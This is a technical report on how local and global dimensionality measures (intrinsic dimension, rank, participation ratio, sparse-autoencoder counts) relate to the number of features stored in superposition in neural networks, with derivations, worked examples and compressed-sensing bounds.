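# Local versus global dimensionality of sparse neural representations

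## What local and global dimensionality measure

The dimensionality of a neural representation is the number of independent directions in which the activity of a group of neurons, artificial or biological, varies. Local dimensionality is the number of directions in which activity can change near one input. Global dimensionality is the number of directions spanned by the responses to all inputs. The two can differ greatly when the representation is sparse, meaning that each input activates only a few of the many features the network encodes.

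### Features as directions

A layer of width $d$ has $d$ neurons. The activation vector $h$ lists their values on one input, and it is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Many inputs give a cloud of points, and every measure of dimension below describes the shape of that cloud.

A feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes, for example that a text is in French or that a picture shows a dog's snout. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear when each feature has its own direction in activation space. The activation vector is then a weighted sum:

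$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i w_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its value on the current input, with zero meaning that the feature is absent. The features may be complicated nonlinear functions of the input; only the step from feature values to activations is linear. Elhage and colleagues said they had no single definition of "feature" they were confident in and worked with three candidates, so any count of features depends on a loosely defined term.

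In a sparse representation, at most $k$ of the $n$ values are nonzero on any input, and the set of active features is the input's support. Sparsity allows superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so when $n$ exceeds $d$ some directions must overlap, and a readout along one of them also picks up a little of the others. If few features are active at once, this interference is rare, and a nonlinear step such as a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, can remove much of it. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were dense, but stored more than two when they were sparse.

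*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. Because overlapping directions alone are easy to achieve, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter definition that also requires a single decoder to recover every feature's value to within a stated error.

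### Three lines in a plane

The smallest useful example has two neurons and three features, with one feature active at a time. The three feature directions lie in the plane at 120° to one another, and each feature's value can be positive or negative. The activations then lie on three lines that cross at the origin.

As long as only one feature is active, we can determine which feature it is and how strong it is from the position of the point. When several features are active at once, different combinations can land on the same point. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours, giving red, green and blue the same three directions. A dark red and a salmon pink then land on the same point, because equal amounts of all three primaries cancel.

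### Local and intrinsic dimension

If a point lies on one of the lines, away from the crossing, a small enough circle around it contains only a piece of that line. The data vary in one direction there, so the local dimension is 1.

The same idea applies to curved shapes. A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue that looks flat close up. The flat space that touches it at a point is the tangent space, whose dimension is the local dimension. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines the intrinsic dimension of a manifold as the number of coordinates that describe the neighbourhood of any of its points. The surface of a cylinder in three-dimensional space has intrinsic dimension 2, and so does each of its tangent planes.

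For a cloud of data, a definition in terms of probability is more practical. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use the pointwise dimension. Write $\mu(B(x,r))$ for the share of the data within distance $r$ of the point $x$. Then

$$D(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

Halving a small radius around a point roughly halves the share of the data within it when the data lie on a line, quarters it in a plane, and divides it by $2^D$ in $D$ dimensions. The definition also works where the three lines cross. Six arms meet there, but the amount of data within radius $r$ on each arm is still proportional to $r$, so the local dimension is again 1.

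The whole figure also has no higher intrinsic dimension than its parts. As Schulte and Rügamer point out, the dimension of a finite union of manifolds is the largest dimension among the pieces (they use the Hausdorff dimension, a standard definition for arbitrary sets). To specify a point in the figure, we need one continuous coordinate for the position along a line and a label for the line. The label adds no dimension, and the number of features affects only how many possible labels there are.

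With a finite sample nobody can take the limit, so researchers estimate the dimension from distances between neighbouring points. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, describe two common procedures. TwoNN divides the distance from each point to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the data have even density over that small patch, the ratio exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-D}$. On a line, then, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points, and in a plane for a quarter of them. TwoNN finds the $D$ that best fits the observed ratios. Levina and Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator uses the nearest $K$ neighbours, at distances $r_1, \dots, r_K$:

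$$\hat{D}(x) = \left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{r_K}{r_j}\right]^{-1}$$

The results are then averaged over all points.

These estimates can be badly wrong. The sample they need grows exponentially with the dimension. According to Fadanni and colleagues, they are useful only up to about ten dimensions and come out too low beyond that. Noise makes TwoNN estimates too high, because random scatter adds directions at short range. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true pointwise dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next in almost any standard network, yet published estimates regularly rise through the early layers. Estimated intrinsic dimension may therefore not even rise and fall with the true dimension.

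### Global linear dimension and the participation ratio

The global linear dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data. It is 2 for data spread along three different lines in a plane, because no single line contains all the data.

To compute it, researchers find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ of the activations' covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along one principal component. The components are perpendicular axes, each of which captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. Strictly, the dimension is the matrix's rank, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. But noise usually makes every eigenvalue nonzero, so the rank in real recordings tends to equal the number of neurons. Researchers therefore often use a threshold. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce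 extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, define linear dimension as the smallest number of principal components that account for a stated share of the variance, such as 80%.

The participation ratio avoids the threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) call the participation ratio a soft count in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly 10. Adding one tiny eigenvalue would raise the rank to 11 but hardly change the ratio. The ratio never exceeds the rank, and if you keep as many leading components as the ratio, they typically explain 70–80% of the variance.

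If the three features are active equally often and with equal spread, the plane's two eigenvalues are equal and the participation ratio is 2. If one feature instead accounts for 80% of the inputs and the other two for 10% each, the variance splits 85 to 15 between the two axes. The participation ratio then drops to about 1.34, and an 80% threshold returns a single dimension, although the three feature directions are unchanged. Only the rank does not depend on how often the network uses each feature. The softer measures depend on both the arrangement of the directions and how often each is used.

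So the picture has local dimension 1, global dimension 2 and three features. Adding more lines through the origin in the same plane would change neither dimension. If two features could be active together with freely varying values, the data would fill patches of the plane and the local dimension would rise to 2. This matches a general result that, under suitable conditions, local dimension equals $k$.

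### Counting with sparse autoencoders

Since neither dimension returns the three, interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, try to find the feature directions themselves. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

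$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Vz + c$$

The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as a ReLU, and the columns of $V$ form a dictionary of directions. Training adjusts $U$, $V$, $b$ and $c$ to make $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping $z$ sparse. Shi and colleagues call the entries of $z$ latents rather than features because the method has to establish whether they match the network's own features.

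A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two counts that look like measures of local and global dimensionality. L0, as defined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), is the mean number of latents active on one token, a word or piece of a word. Dictionary width is the total number of latents. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tracks the two kinds of activity separately during training. One curve shows the number of nonzero entries per input, and another shows which entries have been inactive over the last ten million token occurrences, fewer than 0.025% of the total.

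L0 and dictionary width count an SAE's latents, not dimensions of the data, so they should not be read as $k$ and $n$. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the width, and nearly full use of the dictionary does not show that the width matches $n$. L0 depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty. It also counts any latent that always fires at the same strength, although a constant adds nothing to the local dimension. In the example of the three lines, a ReLU SAE without further tricks needs two latents per line, one for each end, because its latents cannot go negative. It would have an L0 of 1 and a dictionary of six for a network with three features.

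### Three meanings of "number of features"

Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, describe recordings from head-direction cells in mice. The population's activity lies on a ring, and its position on the ring gives the direction the animal is facing. The ring's intrinsic dimension is 1, because one angle is enough to locate any point on it. Its embedding dimension, their term for the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that contains it, is 2 if the ring is flat and higher if it is warped, as it was in the mice.

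Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a flat circle. The SAEs with more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, with one latent per arc, and had slightly lower training loss. The number of features in the circle depends on whether we count underlying variables (one, the angle), encoded directions (two, the horizontal and the vertical) or dictionary entries (4, 8 or 24, depending on the SAE).

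Part of the disagreement between fields comes from what each one counts. Neuroscientists often count underlying variables, so they find a low intrinsic dimension informative. Fadanni and colleagues, for example, treat it as a bound on the number of relevant variables that a population directly encodes. That reading suits a ring, or any case in which all the variables vary together. It fails on the three lines, where only one of three variables is active at a time and the intrinsic dimension is still 1. Interpretability researchers usually mean the number of encoded directions, but in practice they often report the number of dictionary entries, which is in the millions for the largest SAEs.

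The gap between directions and entries could also be large. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common curved feature took up most of an SAE's capacity, and only 3 million features were learned with 100 million latents. They left open whether SAEs on real networks behave this way. Their SAEs did not tile toy shapes whose points also varied in distance from the origin, and real features may well have such shapes. Curved features do exist in real models, though. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that ages, temperatures, days and colours trace smooth curved shapes in the activations of a Llama language model. Below, a feature means one encoded direction with a value attached, unless otherwise noted.

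### "Local" and "global" in other authors

Papers use "local" and "global" in different senses. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues, 2019) uses them for intrinsic dimension measured at short and long distances, respectively. Its example is a sheet of paper, which is locally three-dimensional because it has thickness and globally two-dimensional however one rolls it. A global linear measure gives three for the rolled sheet, because the roll extends in all three dimensions of the room. Bhalla and colleagues use the words for how an SAE captures a manifold, rather than for dimension. An SAE captures a manifold globally when one small group of latents spans all of it, and locally when different latents each cover a patch.

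This report follows Chun and colleagues' usage. Local dimensionality is the number of directions in which the data vary around one point, and global dimensionality is the dimension of the flat space that the whole dataset spans, whether measured by rank, variance threshold or participation ratio. The nearest equivalents in neuroscience are Jazayeri and Ostojic's "intrinsic" and "embedding" dimension, respectively.

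## What each dimension reveals about the number of features in theory

The example of three lines in a plane extends to any number of features. It gives a simple description of sparse data, from which we can derive both the local and the global dimension.

### Sparse data as a union of flat pieces

Consider the list of feature values $f = (f_1, \dots, f_n)$ before the network squeezes it into $d$ neurons. If we fix which $k$ features are active, only those $k$ entries can vary, and the possible lists fill a flat $k$-dimensional subspace. Blumensath (2009), in *Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces*, describes all $k$-sparse vectors as the union of these subspaces. There is one for each way of choosing $k$ features out of $n$, so their number is

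$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}.$$

In the encoding $h = Wf$, the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. The encoding is linear, so it maps each subspace to another flat piece, the span of the $k$ active directions. This piece has dimension $k$ if those directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

Linear independence is easy to achieve with random directions. *Structured Compressed Sensing* (Duarte and Eldar, 2011) reviews methods for recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and defines the spark of a matrix as the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. With $d$ rows, the spark is at most $d+1$, and a matrix with independent random entries from a continuous distribution reaches that maximum with high probability. Any $k \le d$ random directions are then independent, so every piece keeps its full dimension.

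The count $\binom{n}{k}$ is only a maximum because pieces can merge. In the plane, any two of the three directions span the whole plane, so with two features active the three pieces are the same. No two pieces merge if the spark exceeds $k+1$, because a merged piece would contain at least $k+1$ of the directions, and any $k+1$ vectors in a $k$-dimensional space are linearly dependent. If feature values cannot be negative, each piece is a wedge of its subspace, with the same dimension.

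### Local dimension counts active features

Two different pieces of dimension $k$ intersect only in a lower-dimensional subspace. If the $k$ active values vary continuously, a typical point therefore lies on only one piece, at some distance from any other given piece. The data near that point vary in $k$ directions, so the local dimension is $k$.

When the number of active features differs between inputs, the local dimension differs too. A point with three active features has local dimension 3 even if other inputs activate five, because at very short range, points with the same three active features vastly outnumber the rest.

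*Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Wu and Verdú, 2011) uses the information dimension, an average over all points that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1959. Suppose a feature is zero with probability $1-\gamma$ and otherwise takes a value from a continuous distribution. Rényi's theorem gives it an information dimension of $\gamma$. For $n$ independent features the total is $n\gamma$, which is the mean number of active features. A thousand features that are each active 0.5% of the time and ten thousand that are each active 0.05% of the time both give 5. *Almost lossless analog signal separation and probabilistic uncertainty relations* (2015) uses a related measure, the Minkowski dimension, to quantify the number of nonzero entries. The Minkowski dimension is based on how many small balls it takes to cover the data.

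Rényi's definition also makes clear where $n$ disappears. Round each feature value to one of $M$ levels, and count the bits needed to describe an input. The $k$ active values take about $k \log_2 M$ bits. The list of which features are active takes another $\log_2\binom{n}{k}$ bits if all patterns are equally likely. The information dimension is the total divided by $\log_2 M$ as the rounding becomes infinitely fine:

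$$\lim_{M \to \infty} \frac{k \log_2 M + \log_2 \binom{n}{k}}{\log_2 M} = k$$

The number of features, $n$, appears only in the term that vanishes in the limit. For five active features, that term is about 43 bits when $n$ is 1,000 and 60 bits when $n$ is 10,000. So the data contain information about $n$, but taking the limit removes it from the dimension.

### Rank as a lower bound

All the pieces lie in the space spanned by the columns of $W$. If every feature varies and no feature's value is a linear function of the others', the covariance matrix of the activations has the same rank as $W$. Each single piece lies inside the whole, so

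$$k \le \operatorname{rank}(W) \le \min(n, d).$$

Both the local dimension and the rank are therefore lower bounds on the number of features, and the rank is always at least as good a bound.

The rank equals $n$ only when all $n$ directions are linearly independent, which requires $n \le d$. Under superposition $n$ exceeds $d$, so the rank is less than $n$.

A rank below the width does not rule out superposition. In a layer of 100 neurons, a rank of 60 could come from 60 independent features or from 1,000 features whose directions all lie in the same 60-dimensional subspace. The rank equals the number of features only in the first case, and we can't tell from the rank alone which case we are in.

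### Two networks with the same dimensions

Two layers with $d = 100$ neurons, random feature directions and $k = 5$ active features per input have the same local dimension and rank even if one represents 1,000 features and the other 10,000. In both layers, every piece is five-dimensional, so the local dimension is 5, and the pieces together span all 100 dimensions, so the rank is 100.

The first layer has about $8.3 \times 10^{12}$ pieces and the second has about $8.3 \times 10^{17}$, a hundred thousand times as many. But a dimension measures the size of each piece or of the space around them, and adding pieces changes neither once the existing ones span the space.

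In symbols, the ordering that Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe is

$$k \;\ll\; d \;\ll\; n \;\ll\; \sum_{i \le k} \binom{n}{i}$$

The three inequalities are called sparsity, polysemanticity (neurons that respond to several features) and expressivity. The smaller network has $k = 5$, a width of 100 and 1,000 features, which allow about $8.3 \times 10^{12}$ possible patterns of active features, including patterns with fewer than $k$. Local dimension gives $k$, and rank gives the width. No dimension of the activations can exceed the width, so none can equal the number of features, which is larger.

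The number of patterns also makes the local dimension hard to estimate in practice. If all patterns of five features are equally likely in the smaller network, there is about a 94% chance that no two inputs in a sample of a million lie on the same piece. The local dimension of 5 describes the limit of infinitely many points, and estimators based on neighbouring points may never get near it.

### The participation ratio under superposition

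Unlike the rank, the participation ratio can differ between the two networks. To derive it, assume that the features are uncorrelated, that they all have variance $\sigma^2$, and that the directions have unit length. The covariance matrix is then $\sigma^2 WW^\top$. The sum of its eigenvalues is its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), and the sum of their squares is the trace of the squared matrix, a substitution that *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) also uses. The variance cancels:

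$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left[\operatorname{tr}(WW^\top)\right]^2}{\operatorname{tr}\left[(WW^\top)^2\right]} = \frac{n^2}{n + \sum_{i \ne j} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2}$$

The trace is $n$ because each unit direction contributes 1. The denominator is the sum of the squared overlaps between all pairs of directions, including each direction's overlap with itself. If the directions are perpendicular, the overlaps between different directions are zero and the participation ratio is exactly $n$. With more features than neurons, the ratio depends on how the directions are arranged.

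The most even arrangement is a tight frame, a set of directions (such as the three at 120°) for which $WW^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. All $d$ eigenvalues of this matrix are equal, so the participation ratio is exactly $d$, whatever $n$ is. Shi and colleagues show that, for unit directions, the squared overlaps between different features sum to at least $n(n-d)/d$, and that only tight frames reach this minimum. Putting the minimum into the formula gives $\mathrm{PR} = d$ again.

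Random unit directions overlap somewhat more. The squared overlap of two of them averages $1/d$, and there are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, so

$$\mathrm{PR} \approx \frac{n^2}{n + n(n-1)/d} = \frac{nd}{n+d-1} \approx \frac{nd}{n+d}.$$

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected trace of the squared matrix for directions with independent random entries, whose lengths vary a little. For normally distributed entries, this gives $nd/(n+d+1)$, which is practically the same.

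The table applies these formulas to a layer of 100 neurons with five active features per input. "Evenly spread" means that the feature directions are perpendicular when there are up to 100 features and form a tight frame when there are more.

| Features | Local dimension | Rank | PR, evenly spread | PR, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
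| 1,000 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |

When there are few features, the participation ratio is close to their number. If the feature directions are random, the ratio is only half the number of features at $n = d$, because chance overlaps make some eigenvalues much larger than others. As $n$ increases further, the ratio approaches the width $d$.

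Another quantity in Shi and colleagues' survey helps to explain the ceiling. The capacity of a feature is the share of a dimension that it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2}$$

A feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, and the capacities of all features sum to at most the rank. If $n$ unit directions form a tight frame in $d$ dimensions, each feature has capacity $d/n$. With $d = 100$, each capacity is 0.1 for 1,000 features and 0.01 for 10,000, and the capacities sum to 100 in both cases.

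### Solving for the number of features

Since the two networks with random directions have participation ratios of 91 and 99, it is tempting to work backwards. Rearranging the formula gives

$$n \approx \frac{d \cdot \mathrm{PR}}{d - \mathrm{PR}}.$$

In theory this recovers both numbers. In practice the denominator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, which multiplies any relative error in the participation ratio by about $1 + n/d$. That factor is 11 for the smaller network, so a measurement 1% too low or too high would give about 900 or 1,120 features, which might still be useful. For the larger network the factor is 101. A measurement 1% too low would give about 4,950 features, and one 1% too high would give a participation ratio of 100 and an infinite number of features.

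The formula also assumes that the directions are random. For a tight frame, the participation ratio is exactly $d$, so the formula gives an infinite answer for every $n$. Trained networks may well come close to this case. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the directions in trained toy models sometimes resemble an equiangular tight frame, in which all pairs overlap equally.

Unequal variances are a more serious problem, because features in real data are hardly likely to be equally common. If feature $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$ and the directions are random, the same derivation goes through with $n$ replaced by an effective number of features:

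$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) models uneven data with the conventional power law, in which the probability that the $i$-th most common feature is active falls as a power of $i$. If the variances fall as $1/i$, the effective number of features is about 34 for 1,000 features and 58 for 10,000. The participation ratios in our two layers drop to about 25 and 37, and solving for $n$ would return 34 and 58 instead of the true counts. If the variances fall as $1/i^2$, the effective number stays below 2.5 however many features there are. In these cases the participation ratio is still a valid lower bound on $n$, but an extremely weak one.

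Guo and colleagues apply the same formula to the squared lengths of the feature directions. The result ranges from 1 to $n$ and can exceed the width, as it always did in their toy networks with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. But calculating it requires the feature directions, so it can't be used on a network whose features are unknown. In their experiments, narrow networks also gave some features directions of almost zero length, leaving them effectively unrepresented. Such features add nothing to the local dimension or the rank, so both bounds apply only to the features a layer represents, not to all the features in its data.

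The similarity between two networks' activations does depend on $n$. Liu and colleagues consider two layers that encode the same features along independent random directions, and compare their activations on the same inputs using standard similarity scores. For two layers of 100 neurons, their formula gives a score of about 0.09 with 1,000 shared features and 0.01 with 10,000. We could therefore estimate $n$ from the score if we knew that the two layers shared all their features. Otherwise, a low score could also mean that the layers have different features. In the paper's simulations, some pairs with partly shared features scored higher than more compressed pairs with identical features.

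### Binary features

So far, active features have had continuously varying values. If each feature is instead either present or absent, the set of active features determines the point, so the data are a finite set of isolated points with local dimension 0. This follows the general rule for discrete values in *Polarization of the Renyi Information Dimension with Applications to Compressed Sensing* (2013), which gives an information dimension of 1 for continuous distributions and 0 for discrete ones. When some features are graded and others are binary, local dimension counts only the active graded features, so a point with three active graded features and two active binary ones has local dimension 3.

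If features are binary, the local bound still holds but is useless, since it guarantees only that $n$ is at least 0. The rank bound is unaffected, because a binary feature still has a variance, and 1,000 independent binary features in random directions still span all 100 dimensions. The derivation of the participation ratio also still holds, because it used only variances. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' recovery theorems assume binary features, so local dimension would provide no information about the model they study.

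### Correlated values

If two features are always active together and one value determines the other, the pair traces a single curve and adds one local dimension instead of two. *A Structured Construction of Optimal Measurement Matrix for Noiseless Compressed Sensing* (2012) analyzes an intermediate case, in which a value $y$ equals $x$ with probability $1-p$ and otherwise equals $x$ plus Gaussian noise. The pair has dimension 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so its information dimension is $(1-p) + 2p = 1+p$. *Universal Compressed Sensing* (2014) finds that when each entry in a sequence usually repeats the previous one, the sequence's information dimension depends on how often the value jumps.

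Only exact dependence has this effect. Two features with a correlation of 0.9 still fill a thin patch of the plane, so their local dimension and rank are both 2. But their participation ratio is only 1.1, even if their directions are perpendicular.

All the lower bounds on the number of features $n$ still hold when features are correlated. Correlation can raise the participation ratio if the directions overlap, but neither the participation ratio nor the local dimension can exceed the rank, and the rank cannot exceed $n$. Dependence between features lowers the local dimension most, because an exact nonlinear relation, such as $y = x^2$, removes a local dimension without changing the rank, whereas an exact linear relation lowers both. In the extreme case, a few underlying variables determine the values of all features, as in neural populations with curved tuning manifolds, and the local dimension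 equals the number of those variables.

Correlation in whether features occur together matters less than correlation in their values. If certain features never appear on the same input, some of the $\binom{n}{k}$ pieces are missing, but the rest have the same dimension.

### Noise

Noise is the only complication here that can raise both measures above the number of features, so that they are no longer lower bounds. Independent Gaussian noise in every neuron, however weak, spreads the data over all $d$ dimensions. In a layer of 100 neurons that represents only three features, the local dimension and the rank both rise to 100.

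Noise affects the participation ratio less, but the ratio is no longer a strict bound on the number of features. Suppose the three features lie along perpendicular directions with variance 1, and each neuron's noise has variance 0.01. Three eigenvalues are then 1.01 and the other 97 are 0.01, so the participation ratio is 5.2 even though there are only three features.

The global bound is easy to correct in this case because the eigenvalues fall into two clearly separate groups, and counting only the large ones gives 3. The local measure can't be corrected in the usual way, by looking only at distances larger than the noise. Noise of variance 0.01 in each of 100 neurons moves a point by a typical distance of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.01} = 1$, which is as large as the standard deviation of a feature, so the features don't stand out from the noise at any range of distances. Noise that is small in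 each neuron can thus make a local measurement unusable even when the eigenvalues still separate features from noise. This matters most for brain recordings, since a trained network normally produces the same activations for the same input.

### Features with more than one direction

Some features may need several directions. *Subspace Recovery from Structured Union of Subspaces* (2013) generalises the union of flat pieces to allow this. Each feature has its own subspace, and each piece is the sum of the active features' subspaces. The ordinary sparse model is the special case in which every subspace is a line. The number of pieces is still the number of ways to choose the active features.

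In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) write a language model's activations in this form and point out that a feature's subspace can have a higher dimension than the shape the feature traces inside it. In the language model Mistral-7B, days of the week and months form rings. A ring is one-dimensional but lies in a plane. Five active rings of fixed size therefore add 5 to the local dimension, while their subspaces together have dimension 10. If each ring's size can also vary, they add 10 to the local dimension.

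Both bounds hold if $n$ is the number of encoded directions, as elsewhere in this report, so that each ring counts as two. If we count each ring as one feature, the rank can exceed the number of features. For example, three rings in separate planes have rank 6. To get a lower bound on the number of features, we then have to divide the rank by the largest number of directions any feature uses. A rank of 100 guarantees at least 50 features if none uses more than two directions, but only one if a feature can use any number of directions.

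### Dense components

Part of the activation may be dense, meaning that it varies on every input. Shi and colleagues discuss evidence for this in language models, and note that guarantees for recovering sparse features do not directly cover a representation that also contains a dense component.

A dense component with $q$ independent directions adds up to $q$ to the local dimension, because it widens every piece. It may leave the rank unchanged if the sparse features already fill the space. It can also sharply lower the participation ratio, since a component that is always active may have a large variance. If sparse features fill 100 dimensions evenly, adding one dense direction with as much variance as all of them together lowers the participation ratio from 100 to 3.9, although the number of sparse features stays the same.

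If we count the dense directions as features, both lower bounds hold. To bound the number of sparse features alone, we subtract $q$ from the rank. With $q = 20$, a rank of 100 guarantees at least 80 sparse features. The local dimension of our example would rise from 5 to 25, the same as with 25 active sparse features and no dense component.

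## Upper limits on the number of features from sparsity and width

Rank and local dimension give lower bounds on the number of features. For an upper bound, we need the width $d$, the number of active features $k$, and a requirement that some decoder can recover the feature values from the activations. Without that requirement, we could choose a million directions in the activation space of two neurons and call each one a feature. The upper bound depends on how much noise the decoder must tolerate, which inputs it must handle, and what kind of decoder it is.

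### No limit without noise

Suppose two different lists of feature values, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries, produce the same activation vector. Their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and the encoding maps it to zero, so some set of $2k$ or fewer feature directions is linearly dependent. Therefore, if every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent, which is called the spark condition, no two different $k$-sparse lists produce the same activation vector.

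*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every matrix with at least $2k$ rows satisfies the spark condition, however many columns it has. Sparsity and width alone therefore put no upper limit on $n$ once $d$ is at least $2k$. For example, if five features are active at a time, ten neurons are enough for a thousand features or a trillion. If only one feature is active at a time, two neurons are enough, because a plane contains infinitely many lines through the origin and each feature can have its own.

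### How noise creates a limit

If a million evenly spaced lines pass through the origin of a plane, neighbouring lines are about three millionths of a radian apart. An error of two millionths of the activation's length can then move a point closer to the wrong line, so no real network could use such a code.

Shi and colleagues give a counting rule for limited precision. If each neuron's value lies between $-R$ and $R$, and values closer together than $\delta$ are indistinguishable, then $d$ neurons have at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^d$ distinguishable states. Each pattern of $k$ active features needs a state of its own. The number of patterns is at least $(n/k)^k$, so

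$$k \ln\frac{n}{k} \;\le\; d \,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{2R}{\delta}\right).$$

The left side is roughly the information needed to list the active features, and the right side is the information the neurons can hold. The information dimension doesn't include the bits for this list because it is defined in the limit of infinitely fine rounding. At finite precision, these bits limit $n$.

This argument gives a width that is necessary. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a width of the same form that is sufficient. As Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, summarise the classical result, a width of order $k \log(n/k)$ allows exact recovery of every $k$-sparse list of feature values. The decoder considers all lists that would produce the observed activations and picks the one with the smallest sum of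 absolute values. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, write the condition as

$$d \ge C k \ln\frac{n}{k},$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $d$, $k$ or $n$. Suitable random directions meet it with high probability. They also make recovery stable, because they roughly preserve the distances between sparse lists. A small disturbance of the activations then causes only a small error in the recovered values.

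Solving for $n$ gives the ceiling:

$$n \approx k \, e^{d/(Ck)}$$

### A worked example

If 50 features are active on each input in a layer of 768 neurons, the width of the smallest GPT-2 language model, then $d/k$ is 15.36. If the unknown constant $C$ is 1, the ceiling is $50 \times e^{15.36}$, or about $2 \times 10^8$ features. Doubling $C$ to 2 lowers the ceiling by a factor of about 2,000, to $50 \times e^{7.68}$, or about $10^5$.

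An error in $k$ matters about as much, as the table shows for the same 768 neurons.

| Active features | Ceiling for $C = 1$ | Ceiling for $C = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $5 \times 10^{14}$ | $1 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 40 | $9 \times 10^{9}$ | $6 \times 10^{5}$ |
| 50 | $2 \times 10^{8}$ | $1 \times 10^{5}$ |
| 60 | $2 \times 10^{7}$ | $4 \times 10^{4}$ |
| 100 | $2 \times 10^{5}$ | $5 \times 10^{3}$ |

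Near $k = 50$ active features and $C = 1$, raising $k$ by 1% lowers the upper limit on the number of features by about 13%, and raising $C$ by 1% lowers it by about 14%.

The upper limit on the number of features $n$ falls as the number of active features $k$ rises, because each additional active feature uses up some of the layer's limited precision. Local dimension equals $k$ when the active values vary freely, so a larger local dimension raises the lower bound on $n$ and lowers the upper bound. A high local dimension therefore does not indicate that a layer has many features in total.

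Neither of the usual ways to estimate $k$ is accurate enough for this formula. Nearest-neighbour estimates of local dimension are too low above about ten dimensions, which makes the upper limit too high. If an estimator returned 25 for a layer with 50 active features, the upper limit for $C = 1$ would be more than two million times too high. The other estimate, a sparse autoencoder's L0, depends on the sparsity penalty. L0 is also an average, so if it is used as $k$, the guarantee doesn't cover inputs with more active features than average.

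The constant $C$ is also hard to determine. In the counting argument it equals $1/\ln(1 + 2R/\delta)$. If each neuron has 256 distinguishable levels, $C$ is about 0.18, and the upper limit for 50 active features is about $5 \times 10^{38}$ features, which is valid but far too high to be useful. Practical decoders that must tolerate noise need a larger $C$. If $C$ is above about 5.6, however, the formula gives fewer than 768 features. Perpendicular directions can already hold 768, so the formula no longer gives an upper limit.

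### The limit depends on the decoder

The sparse decoder above solves an optimisation problem for every input, whereas a neural network layer only takes weighted sums of the activations and applies a nonlinear function to each. The next layer may therefore be unable to extract a feature that the optimiser can recover.

Shi and colleagues compare a ReLU decoder with a linear one on a single neuron that stores two features in opposite directions, so that its activation is $f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active independently with probability $p$. The ReLU decoder interprets positive activations as the first feature and negative ones as the second, so it errs only when both are active. At $p = 0.05$ it explains about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains 50% for any $p$. If we count a feature as stored only when the decoder explains at least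 90% of its variance, the neuron stores two features under the ReLU decoder and none under the linear one.

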